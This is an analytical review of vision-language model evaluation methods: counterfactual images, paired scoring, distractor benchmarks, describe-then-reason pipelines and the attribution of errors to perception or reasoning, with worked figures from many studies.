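Redrawing the bar and adding the dog's fifth leg both change the detail that determines the answer. But dogs are commonly known to have four legs, whereas the height of bar B can be learned only from the chart, so a model may follow the edited chart and still fail on the dog. Researchers call pictures like the five-legged dog counterfactual images.

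The question must be clearly about the picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 images of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, with two different questions. The right answer is "blue" when the question is about the colour of this strawberry, and "red" when it is about the usual colour of a strawberry. Either answer would be defensible if the question were vague, such as "What colour are strawberries?"

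### Making and checking the pictures

Image generators tend to draw things as they usually are, which is the same bias the test is meant to detect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to draw an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. If nobody checks the images against the answer key, a model that correctly answers "four" will be scored as biased.

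*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) shows how often this kind of generation fails. Human checkers accepted 88.9% of the pictures with a changed colour, but only 38.5% of those with a changed spatial relation and 36.4% of those with a changed count (110 of 302). If the researchers had kept all 302 counting pictures and marked answers against the intended counts, a model that counted every picture correctly would have scored 36%, assuming none of the rejected pictures showed the intended count.

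A generator may also change the style of the picture or small details elsewhere in it. The same study had Gemini redraw the ordinary pictures too, so that both kinds came from the same image model. For charts, it is simpler to change one number in the data and replot it with the same code.

### Scoring the original and the edit together

Suppose a test pairs each original image with an edited version and uses the same yes/no question for both, where the right answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the edit. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer both times, so it is right about exactly one image in each pair and scores 50% per item and 0% per pair. A model that guesses at random also averages 50% per item, but it gets both images right in 25% of pairs on average.

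More generally, if a model reads both images correctly in a share s of the pairs and gives the same answer to both images in the rest,

accuracy per item = s + (1 − s)/2,  accuracy per pair = s

With s at 40%, the model scores 70% per item, which looks respectable, and 40% per pair.

Vo and colleagues showed five models classic optical illusions, along with versions modified so that the right answer was reversed. Average accuracy was 50.9%, about what guessing would give. But it was 23.7% on the modified versions, so it must have been about 78% on the originals. The models mostly gave the well-known answer to the classic illusion, whether or not the image had been modified.

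A model can use the image and still get a low pair score. If it reads each image correctly 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both images right in only 64% of pairs. It therefore helps to report accuracy on the original and edited images separately, alongside the pair score.

Paired scoring for VLMs goes back at least to *HallusionBench*, by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023). They wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about charts, tables, maps, illusions and other material, and edited 181 of the 346 images by hand. On one map, for example, they swapped Delaware and Arizona. Their question-pair accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. If a question could also be answered from general knowledge, they included a version with no image, for which "uncertain" was an acceptable answer.

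GPT-4V got 67.6% of the individual answers right but only 31.4% of the question pairs, compared with 46.0% and 15.6% for random guessing. On the edited images alone, GPT-4V scored 38.4%, about the same as random guessing (39.1%). LLaVA-1.5, which tended to say "yes", scored 47.1% on individual answers, slightly better than random guessing, and 9.5% on pairs, which was worse.

Guan and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. If a model answered correctly for the original image and gave the same answer for the edited one, they attributed the failure to stored knowledge. By their rules, stored knowledge accounted for 22% of GPT-4V's failures and misreading for 46%, while the rest were mixed or unclear. The rule for stored knowledge is too broad, since a model that overlooks a small edit will also repeat its first answer.

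It is hard to say how much models have improved on this test. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) gives HallusionBench scores of 69.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 64.8 for GPT-5.1, but does not state which accuracy measure it uses. GPT-5.1 is slightly behind GPT-4V if the scores are for individual answers, but does twice as well if they are for pairs.

### Adding irrelevant content

Distract-Bench, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, tests whether models can ignore irrelevant content. Its questions come from MMMU and two sets of visual mathematics problems, MathVision and MathVista. Experts added a distractor to 100 of the images by hand. Each distractor had to be factually correct, plausible and irrelevant to the answer, but it could suggest a wrong line of reasoning. GPT-5.5 then used these examples to write editing instructions for the other images, and OpenAI's image generator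 GPT-Image2 carried them out. Experts checked every result, and 506 items remained.

| Model | Original images | With distractor | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning models built on it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

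All six reasoning models lost more accuracy than the models they were built on. With ordinary corruptions of the same 506 images, the reasoning models kept a slightly larger share of their accuracy on average than those base models did, so the weakness was not general. Sun and colleagues conclude that once a model picks up an irrelevant detail, long reasoning can build on it and make the mistake worse.

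The direction of the result is fairly convincing, but its size is uncertain. The extra losses range from 9 to 33 questions per model, and five of the six comparisons use the same Qwen2.5-VL run, so chance variation in that run would affect all five. GPT-Image2 also redrew the pictures, which may account for some of the loss. The items seem fairly easy, too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 80.0% of them right without distractors, compared with an average of 46.6% on the MathVision and MathVista sets that the researchers tested in full.

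Sun and colleagues then checked whether the models' answers mentioned the distractor. GPT-5 mentioned it in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones, and the other models also mentioned it more often when they were wrong. This suggests that distractors often enter the reasoning, but not that they caused all of those errors. About 57 of GPT-5's answers were wrong and mentioned the distractor, but its score fell by only 18 questions, so it would probably have missed many of the 57 without the distractor.

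*Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests models on ScienceQA questions with added distractions. A main finding is that distracting text can do more harm than distracting pictures. Most models lost accuracy and gave worse explanations. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the more robust models, and changing the prompt helped only modestly.

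*On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier preprint of the same study, with the same benchmark and main findings but fewer authors and older models. Its detailed results make the comparison between text and pictures less clear. The averages below cover the eleven models with complete results.

| Distraction | Average drop (points) |
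|---|---|
| Unrelated picture added to a question that had none | 1.8 |
| Unrelated picture content added to the question's own picture | 2.2 |
| Distracting text inserted into an existing hint | 2.7 |
| Distracting hint added to a question that had none | 5.1 |

Most of the difference comes from the newly added hints. The distractions were also unequal, because the pictures showed things like landscapes, abstract art and everyday objects, while some of the text contradicted the correct information. Following a false hint is a different failure from being distracted by an irrelevant picture. A fairer comparison would present the same statement once as text in the prompt and once as writing in the image.

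### Familiar things with a part added or missing

The VLMBias benchmark, by Vo and colleagues, contains animals with an extra leg, Adidas-like logos with a fourth stripe, and altered flags, chessboards and other patterns. In 2025, they tested five leading models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five answered every question about the familiar originals correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.1% on the main test's counting and illusion questions, and 2.1% on animal legs. Across the benchmark, the models gave the familiar but wrong answer 75.7% of the time.

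They also asked direct yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for 100% of the original images and 25.1% of the altered ones, which averages to 62.6% if the two kinds are weighted equally. If each altered image is paired with its original and both answers must be correct, the score is 25.1%.

Some of the tasks are hard for people too. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so not every model error shows that prior knowledge outweighed the picture.

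*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) rules out this explanation more convincingly. The researchers made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small counts, and checked every pair by hand. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 98.9% of the originals and 97.5% of the altered pictures. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the originals and 49.5% on the altered pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the originals, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered pictures. Its pair score, the share of pairs with both pictures answered correctly, must therefore lie between 44.4% and 47.5%, although its average per item is 72.2%.

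In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Each question had four options, and one of the three wrong ones was always the usual count. If the models had miscounted and picked a wrong option at random, only a third of their errors would have been the usual count.

A no-image baseline can miss this failure. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal" and found almost no change in the results. The models apparently recognised the parrot in the picture and recalled how many legs parrots have. A model asked about "this animal" couldn't do that without the picture, so its accuracy might be much higher with the picture than without it, even though it never counted the legs.

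Other tests in the study support this explanation. Blurring everything except the counted parts, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Telling the models that some images were altered and to count only what they saw also raised it by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Models gave the usual count in 64–67% of answers when a part was missing, but in only 22–36% when one had been added. Evaluators should report removals and additions separately, because the proportion of each can strongly affect the average.

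### How newer models do

Scores on VLMBias have risen a lot but unevenly since 2025. The first four scores in the table come from the *Seed1.8 Model Card*, and the last three come from ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page, which includes results for a model updated in April 2026.

| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 |
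| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April version | 80.6 |

ByteDance's own Seed models lead both of its tables. VLMBias has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on its pictures or similar ones. The higher scores may partly reflect familiarity with five-legged animals and four-striped logos.

CounterCount uses newer pictures and reports less encouraging results, but Alzahrani and colleagues ran its main test with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the models' scores. When they switched reasoning on for four open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of only 3.8 points. They did not report the same test for the study's two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which might gain more.

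Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found large drops in accuracy on a wider range of material. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, covers missing or extra parts, counts, clothing, common objects and brain scans. For the scans, they replaced the tumour region with the same region from another type of MRI image and asked whether the picture was consistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered images, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts deliberately stated what is usually true, so these results don't estimate everyday accuracy. Both models also got more than a fifth of the originals wrong, so some of their errors on the altered images probably had nothing to do with prior knowledge.

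The researchers also made the altered detail easier to see by giving the models crops and zoomed views of the relevant region. This helped the two commercial models, but had little effect on several open models or made them worse.

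## Adding a comprehension stage before the reasoning

Besides giving a model a closer view of the image, an evaluator can have it write down what the image shows before it reasons. Adding this comprehension stage makes the evaluation two-stage. In one-stage evaluation, the model answers directly from the image and the question. The comprehension stage sometimes raises accuracy, and it always produces a written description of the image that the evaluator can check.

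### The procedure

For the chart with bars at 37 and 52, the procedure has three steps:

1. **Describe.** The evaluator sends the chart and asks the model to list every bar with its label and value, without calculating anything. A correct description is "A is 37, B is 52".
2. **Check.** The evaluator compares the description with the data behind the chart and records whether it is right, but passes it on unchanged.
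3. **Answer.** The model receives the description with the question about the sum, and should answer 89.

The evaluator also runs the same questions in one stage, with the same options and scoring, because the two-stage score means little without that comparison.

The ban on calculating keeps the description separate from the reasoning. If the description already gives the total as 89, the second stage only has to copy it. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a similar instruction for mathematical figures, under which the model must give every number and label but must not solve the problem.

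*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) writes the two stages as

p ~ π(· | x),  r ~ π(· | x, p)

The model π first produces a description p from the image x, then its reasoning r from both the image and the description. The description counts as correct if it matches p*, a reference text that contains all the visual information needed for the task. For the chart, p* is two labelled values, so a program can check the description.

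Longer descriptions need a judge, so *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to compare 1,045 descriptions of picture puzzles with human-verified references. Its verdicts matched human ones 92.8% of the time.

Their breakdown of the final accuracy shows when the extra stage can pay off:

accuracy = d × a₁ + (1 − d) × a₀

Here d is the share of correct descriptions, a₁ is the accuracy after a correct description, and a₀ is the accuracy after a faulty one. Suppose a model describes 80% of charts correctly, and answers 95% of questions correctly after a correct description and 10% after a faulty one. Its two-stage accuracy is 78%. If the model gets 85% right in one stage, describing the chart first lowers its accuracy by 7 percentage points.

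### Choices in the design

A single prompt can ask for both the description and the answer, which saves a call. But a model that reasons in hidden text may solve the problem before it writes the description. With two calls, the evaluator can get the description before giving the model the question, and can pass the same description to several reasoners. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) instead prompts the model to alternate between marked blocks for recognition and for thinking. This suits long problems, where it may become clear only halfway through which details are needed, but it leaves no single description to check.

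The instruction for describing the image can be general or specific to the question. Qiao and colleagues compared the two in Prism, using 15 VLMs and the benchmark MMStar. Their general instruction asks for scenes, objects, relationships, positions and any text. For the question-specific version, a language model reads the question without the image and adds what to look for. Their example of an addition, for a question about the smallest bar in a chart, is "the heights of all bars and their values". The addition must not reveal the question, the answer options or any reasoning.

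The question-specific instruction raised the overall accuracy of all 15 models by 0.6 to 6.1 points, and took GPT-4o from 48.4% to 54.5%. Rewording the general instruction had much less effect, with six versions giving GPT-4o between 47.1% and 48.4%. No description can include everything in a busy picture, so some guidance is reasonable. But deciding which details matter is part of solving the problem, and a general description leaves that decision to the second stage. *NL-Eye* (2024), a benchmark on drawing inferences from images, suggests that descriptions can fail by omitting necessary details or by including too many others.

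Withholding the image in the second stage makes the measurement cleaner and the test stricter, because the model then gets all its information about the picture from the description. With step-by-step reasoning on 436 MathVerse problems, Ding and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B got 72.5% right from the image and 60.3% from its own description, while InternVL3.5-8B got 66.5% and 58.9%. Given a text version written by people, the two models got 75.9% and 71.1%, respectively. The problems can therefore be put into words, but the models' own descriptions omitted or misstated something.

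If the image stays available during reasoning, the model can recover a detail that the description left out, but the evaluator no longer knows whether the answer came from the image or the description. The model may also fail to correct a faulty description. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that when open models were given an image with a deliberately wrong caption, they ignored the caption altogether in most of their correct responses. In other cases, the model accepted the caption and described the scene to fit it.

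Using the same model to describe the image and then to reason shows whether describing first helps that model. Substituting a stronger model for the description in one run and for the reasoning in another can show which stage limits the result. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) makes both substitutions and counts how many failures each one fixes. The counts depend on which stronger models the evaluator picks.

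When a task has several images, describing them together can reveal the solution. A model that sees an ARC grid before and after the change may write that the green shape moved two cells to the right, which is the rule it was supposed to work out in the reasoning stage. Describing each image in a separate call prevents this, but the model may then use different names for the same shape.

The second stage sometimes refuses to answer because the description contains too little information. When Qiao and colleagues compare describers, they count a refusal as the describer's failure. When they compare reasoners, or compare two-stage with one-stage accuracy, they replace it with a random choice, so that reasoners aren't penalized for refusing instead of guessing. The choice of rule probably had little effect on their results, because four describers appear in both kinds of comparison with the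 same reasoner, and each one's score differs by only 0.1 to 0.6 points between the two.

### The first versions, with GPT-4V

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (*Lost in Translation*, 2023) proposed vision-depicting prompting after they found that GPT-4V solved some problems much better as text than as images. They asked the model to describe the image, then to answer using both the description and the image. On school word problems printed as images, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.96, the same as with typed text. On equations, limits and series, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.66, compared with 0.80 for typed text. They summarize the improvement as over 30%, but only the word problems improved that much.

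Word problems are the easiest case for this method because the image contains only text, which the description can copy in full. Mathematical notation is harder to copy. In a separate test, GPT-4V transcribed 87% of the equation images correctly. If it solved those as accurately as typed equations (0.80) and failed on the rest, its accuracy would be 0.87 × 0.80, or 0.70. That is close to the observed 0.66, so copying errors may explain most of the remaining gap.

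*Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, 2023) introduces a visual chain-of-thought prompt (v-CoT) that combines comprehension and reasoning in one call. It instructs the model to describe the information in the image that the question requires, reason from that information step by step, and then state the answer.

| Task | Number of tasks | GPT-4V | GPT-4V with v-CoT |
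|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts (ChartQA) | 302 | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 200 | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| ARC puzzles | 80 | 31.2% | 40.5% |
| Database queries from a pictured table (Spider) | 206 | 84.3% | 86.2% |

The samples are small, so the gains amount to only about 11 questions on charts, three in mathematics and seven on ARC. The description step also accounts for only part of them. Singh and colleagues also tested a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning from the image without a description, and v-CoT beat it by 1.1 to 4.7 points. The description therefore contributed at most about half of the 9.3-point gain on ARC, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning contributed the rest.

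On ARC, v-CoT did worse than a pipeline in which InstructBlip, an older VLM, wrote captions and the text-only GPT-4 solved the puzzles from those captions by writing short programs. The pipeline got 51.2% right, while InstructBlip alone got 23.4%. It would be surprising if such a weak model described the grids well enough for GPT-4 to do this. GPT-4 may also have received the grids as tables of numbers, which is how the study represents them, and in that case the result is weak evidence about captions.

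Describing the image first did not prevent all visual mistakes. On one chart with two lines in different shades of yellow, GPT-4V reasoned correctly but read the wrong line. On ARC, it sometimes placed blocks one cell too high or too low.

### Prism: changing one stage at a time

In Prism's second stage, a language model works only from the description, not the image. To compare describers, Qiao and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the reasoner and changed only the VLM that wrote the descriptions. Each VLM followed question-specific instructions. The table compares the resulting MMStar scores with those of the same VLMs answering alone.

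| VLM | Answering alone | Describing for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 54.5% |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters | 51.6% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion (Vicuna) | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 33.1% | 38.1% |

The strong models lost accuracy because GPT-3.5 reasoned less well than they did, and the small ones gained because it reasoned better. Among the three LLaVA-NeXT models, the gap between largest and smallest shrank from 14.0 points to 3.7. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the small models perceived nearly as much as the large ones, and that weak reasoning had lowered their scores. But a weak reasoner can also hide differences between descriptions if it fails to use the extra detail in the better ones.

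The second comparison, which kept the descriptions fixed and changed the reasoner, suggests that using GPT-3.5 did hide some of the difference between the descriptions. With GPT-4o's descriptions, replacing GPT-3.5 with Llama-3-70B raised accuracy from 54.7% to 59.3%. With LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions, accuracy stayed at 38.5%. The stronger reasoner could use the detail in GPT-4o's descriptions but could not supply facts missing from LLaVA's.

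When GPT-4o took both roles, it scored 61.0% on MMStar, compared with 61.6% when it answered in one stage, a difference of about nine of the 1,500 questions. On this benchmark, GPT-4o could apparently put nearly everything it needed into words. It may not have answered the same questions correctly both ways, since gains on some could have offset losses on others.

Prism's perception score also depends on how well a model writes and follows instructions. When asked to pay attention to a man's hair, the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT described its length, colour and texture, while the 7-billion-parameter version described his clothes and what he was doing. The smaller model may have perceived the hair but failed to follow the instruction.

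### Describing each image in isolation

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, applied two-stage evaluation to puzzles in the style of ARC. A puzzle consists of a few worked examples, each an input x and its output y, and one new input:

T = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁}

In one-stage evaluation, the model predicts the missing output directly, as f(T). In the two-stage version, a function g first turns each image into a description, and the descriptions join the images in the puzzle:

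T̃ = {(x₁, g(x₁), y₁, g(y₁)), …, (xₙ, g(xₙ), yₙ, g(yₙ)), (xₙ₊₁, g(xₙ₊₁))}

The second stage predicts the output as h(T̃). If an output is a label instead of an image, g leaves it unchanged. In practice, g is a VLM prompted to focus on features people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes. It receives one image at a time, so it cannot compare an input with its output and include clues about the rule.

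The study used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC puzzles use small coloured grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees two groups of line drawings, one whose drawings share a concept and one whose drawings don't, and must say which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, some combinations of objects make a board light up, and the model must predict whether a new combination will, or say that the examples aren't enough to tell.

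| Puzzles | Model in both stages | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in points, but the evidence for the Mini-ARC gain is stronger. The Mini-ARC scores correspond to 12 and 30 correct answers out of 149, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The Bongard-LOGO scores seem to come from 100 puzzles, in which case the gain is significant under McNemar's test only if at most ten answers went from right to wrong. Guessing gets half of those puzzles right, so GPT-4o rose from 12 to 23 points above chance.

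The interpretation of the ACRE result depends on how the researchers scored the puzzles. Each puzzle has four queries with three possible answers. If they scored queries separately, guessing would get 33% right, and describing the image first only brought LLaVA-1.5 up to chance level. If all four answers had to be right, guessing would get about 1%, and LLaVA-1.5 would be well above chance both with and without the description.

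LLaVA-1.5 also answered ACRE questions using descriptions written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. It got 82.5% right, compared with 34.5% using its own descriptions. GPT-4o answering alone in one stage got 93.0%. Better descriptions therefore closed 48 of the 58.5 points between LLaVA-1.5 using its own descriptions and GPT-4o. The study did not test the reverse, with LLaVA-1.5 describing and GPT-4o reasoning, which would show how much a better reasoner could do with poor descriptions.

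Wang and colleagues credit the gains entirely to better perception. However, the second stage also gives the model more text, more computation and a hint to think in terms of objects, so the accuracy figures alone do not establish that better perception explains all of the gains.

### Small models, and training a model to describe

Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, challenge Prism's finding that the size of the language model has little effect on how well a VLM describes images. They built VLMs with the same vision encoder and training data but with language models of 8, 4, 1.7 or 0.6 billion parameters, and used them as describers in a setup like Prism's. One 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the question-specific instructions, so differences in that skill could not affect the comparison. Shrinking the describer from 8 billion parameters to 0.6 billion lowered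 scores by an average of 15 points on the kinds of task the models were trained on, and by 7 points on MMStar. Shrinking the reasoner lowered scores by about as much. This is better evidence on the effect of size than Prism's, because Prism mostly compared finished models that also differed in other ways.

At first, separating image description from reasoning made performance worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter VLM averaged 76.8% on six familiar benchmarks when it answered alone. When it instead described the image for a larger, 4-billion-parameter reasoner, the average fell to 69.4%. The largest drop, from 83.4% to 59.4%, was on TextVQA, which tests questions about text in photographs. The VLM had been trained to answer such questions, but not to describe everything that an answer might need.

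Endo and Yeung-Levy then trained the VLM on general captions and on descriptions tailored to particular questions, and let the reasoner work step by step. The average score rose to 85.3%, and the TextVQA score to 90.1%. For the tailored descriptions, they turned each question and its correct answer into a statement and asked another VLM to describe the details relevant to it. The trained VLM may therefore have learned to include the answer along with the evidence, in which case some of the reasoning would happen in the first stage.

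Another approach changes how the model chooses the words of its answer. In *Visual Description Grounding Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Reasoning in LVLMs*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) place the model's own description before the question. At each step of the answer, the method discards every token that is much less likely than the most likely one. It then compares the remaining tokens with the model's predictions at each position j in the prompt, which includes the description. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a single token w, the resulting score simplifies to

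score(w) = −min_j KL( one-hot(w) ‖ p(· | x_<j) ) = max_j log p(w | x_<j)

where x_<j is the text before position j. A token scores highly if the model considered it likely anywhere in the prompt. In the chart example, the numbers 37 and 52 appear in the description and would probably score well. The correct answer, 89, appears nowhere, so the method could push the model towards repeating a bar's value instead of adding the two.

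Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless report gains of 2–33% across several benchmarks and models, on mathematics as well as general questions. These percentages are relative increases in scores that GPT-4 gave on a scale of 1 to 5, not gains in accuracy. The largest gain was for LLaVA-1.5 on MathVista, where the score rose from 1.65 to 2.19.

### Current models

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used staged evaluation to test five models, including two leading 2026 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 209 puzzles, made from pictures of everyday things, the model must complete a pattern or a sequence or find the odd one out. The researchers kept only puzzles that could be fully described in text without revealing the rule. The model describes the puzzle as if for someone who cannot see it, then reasons and answers, all in a single response. The counts in the table were calculated from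 the published percentages.

| Model | Correct descriptions, of 209 | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 25 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 130 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 193 | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
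| GPT-5.6 Sol | 177 | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasise that even the strongest models get 9–12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly. The last column, which is not in their paper, seems at least as important. The three older models rarely solved a puzzle they had described incorrectly, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved such puzzles just as often as those they had described correctly.

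Some of those descriptions were probably fine, because the judge disagreed with people on about 13 and 17 of the 209 descriptions for these two models, and a description can fail over a detail that the answer doesn't need. The models may also have solved the puzzle in hidden reasoning before they wrote the description, as the researchers acknowledge. The description in a single response is therefore weak evidence of what these two models based their answers on. A better test for them would use two calls and withhold the image in the second.

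### When describing first helps

In most of these comparisons that used one model for both stages, describing the image first raised accuracy when the model could still see the image. When the description replaced the image, accuracy fell or stayed about the same. The main exception is *Caption This, Reason That* (Weng, Webb and colleagues, 2025), which reports marked gains when models that did poorly on the images reasoned from their own captions. Its pictures show objects from eight categories in four possible positions, and the tasks ask about category and position. A caption that states both therefore leaves out almost nothing the model needs, as with an image of a printed word problem.

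An exact angle or the height of an unlabelled bar is much harder to put into words. If the description puts bar B at "a little above 50", no reasoner can recover the exact value of 52. The evaluator can find such cases before running any model by asking people to solve the problem from the reference description alone, without the image.

A description also helps more when it supplies something that the model would otherwise miss. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave three of their models the verified reference descriptions along with the images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gains were largest where its own descriptions had been worst:

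| Type of puzzle | Correct descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gain from the reference description (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sequence | 30.0% | 28.4 |
| Completing a pattern | 70.4% | 10.2 |
| Finding the odd one out | 84.3% | 4.0 |

GPT-4o, which already described 92% of the puzzles correctly, gained only 2.0 to 5.9 points. A separate stage may also add little for models that reason step by step anyway, because they often start by listing what the image contains.

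Errors in the first stage can make the final answers less accurate. Ding and colleagues had models draw a box around every instance of the relevant object, then gave each model its own boxes before asking the question. On altered pictures from the VLMBias benchmark, such as animals with an extra leg, this raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%. The accuracy of InternVL3.5-8B, which rarely drew the correct number of boxes, fell from 10.5% to 7.2%.

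The researchers also asked whether an object was present in photographs from which it had been edited out. Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes drew a box where the object used to be. On the photographs where it did this, it correctly answered that the object was absent 46.7% of the time when asked directly, but when given its own box first, it always said the object was there.

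## Deciding whether a failure lies in seeing or in reasoning

When a model gets a question about the sum of two bars in a chart wrong, the evaluator wants to know whether it misread the bars or added their values incorrectly, because the remedies differ. A sharper image may fix a misreading, but it won't help a model that reads 37 and 52 correctly and adds them to get 79.

### A two-factor model of accuracy

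The simplest useful formula assumes that a model either reads an image correctly or doesn't:

accuracy = p·r + (1 − p)·g

Here p is the chance that the model reads everything it needs, r is the chance that it then reasons to the right answer, and g is the chance that it answers correctly after a misreading. Suppose p is 0.9, r is 0.8 and g is 0.25, the chance of guessing right among four options. Accuracy is 0.72 + 0.025, or 74.5%. If blur lowers p to 0.6 and changes nothing else, accuracy falls to 0.48 + 0.10, or 58%.

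Accuracy alone does not determine p and r. With g at 0.25, a score of 74.5% fits a model that reads every image correctly and reasons correctly 74.5% of the time. It also fits a model that reads 66% of the images correctly and never makes a reasoning mistake. The drop in accuracy under blur does not determine p and r either, because it equals the fall in p multiplied by r − g. A drop of 16.5 points could mean that p fell by 0.30 with r at 0.8, or by 0.22 with r at 1.

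One more measurement is enough if the formula holds. The evaluator can give the model a correct text version of each problem and use its accuracy there as r. Then

p = (accuracy − g) / (r − g)

which gives 0.495/0.55, or 0.9, in the example. The evaluator can also estimate p from the share of correct descriptions in a comprehension stage, and r from the accuracy after correct descriptions. The two methods may disagree, since the problems that a model describes correctly are probably easier than average.

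It is also necessary to measure g. On the picture puzzles of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well after a faulty description as after a correct one, so r − g is near zero and the formula cannot be used to estimate p for either model.

### Labelling each error by the first step that failed

Wang and colleagues, who had models describe each image of an ARC-style puzzle before solving it, also read the models' written reasoning to find out where it went wrong. They divide the solution into four steps:

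1. perceive the worked examples;
2. infer the rule from them;
3. perceive the new input;
4. apply the rule to it.

They assigned each wrong answer to the earliest step that failed. The table groups steps 1 and 3 as perception and steps 2 and 4 as reasoning.

| Puzzles (number checked) | Method | Correct | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (50) | One stage | 6 | 39 | 5 |
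| Mini-ARC (50) | Two stages | 13 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | One stage | 62 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO (100) | Two stages | 73 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE (50) | One stage | 12 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE (50) | Two stages | 18 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE (50) | Two stages, GPT-4o describing for LLaVA-1.5 | 41 | 0 | 9 |

On Mini-ARC, 39 of the 44 one-stage errors were perceptual, and all but one of those concerned the worked examples. Across the three sets, 103 of the 120 one-stage errors were perceptual.

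Perfect vision might not have fixed all 103 errors. If a model misreads the first grid, the labeller stops there and doesn't learn whether the model could have found the rule from a correct reading. On Mini-ARC, having GPT-4o describe the images first removed 15 perception errors but added eight reasoning errors, so it solved only seven more puzzles. Among the puzzles that got past both perception steps, it solved 6 of 11 in one stage and 13 of 26 in two. At that rate, it would fail about half of Mini-ARC even if it read every grid correctly.

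Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' puzzles can be used to check roughly how far such labels overstate the benefit of better perception. The next table compares the number of errors that followed a faulty description with the net number of errors that disappeared when the model received a verified description along with the image. The counts come from the published percentages for 209 puzzles.

| Model | All errors | Errors after a faulty description | Net errors removed by a verified description |
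|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 153 | 141 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101 | 61 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 14 | 7 |

Attributing each error to the earliest step that failed would put 92% of LLaVA's errors down to perception, yet supplying correct descriptions removed only 29% of them. The small models may have used the added text poorly, so the last column could understate how much they would gain from better perception.

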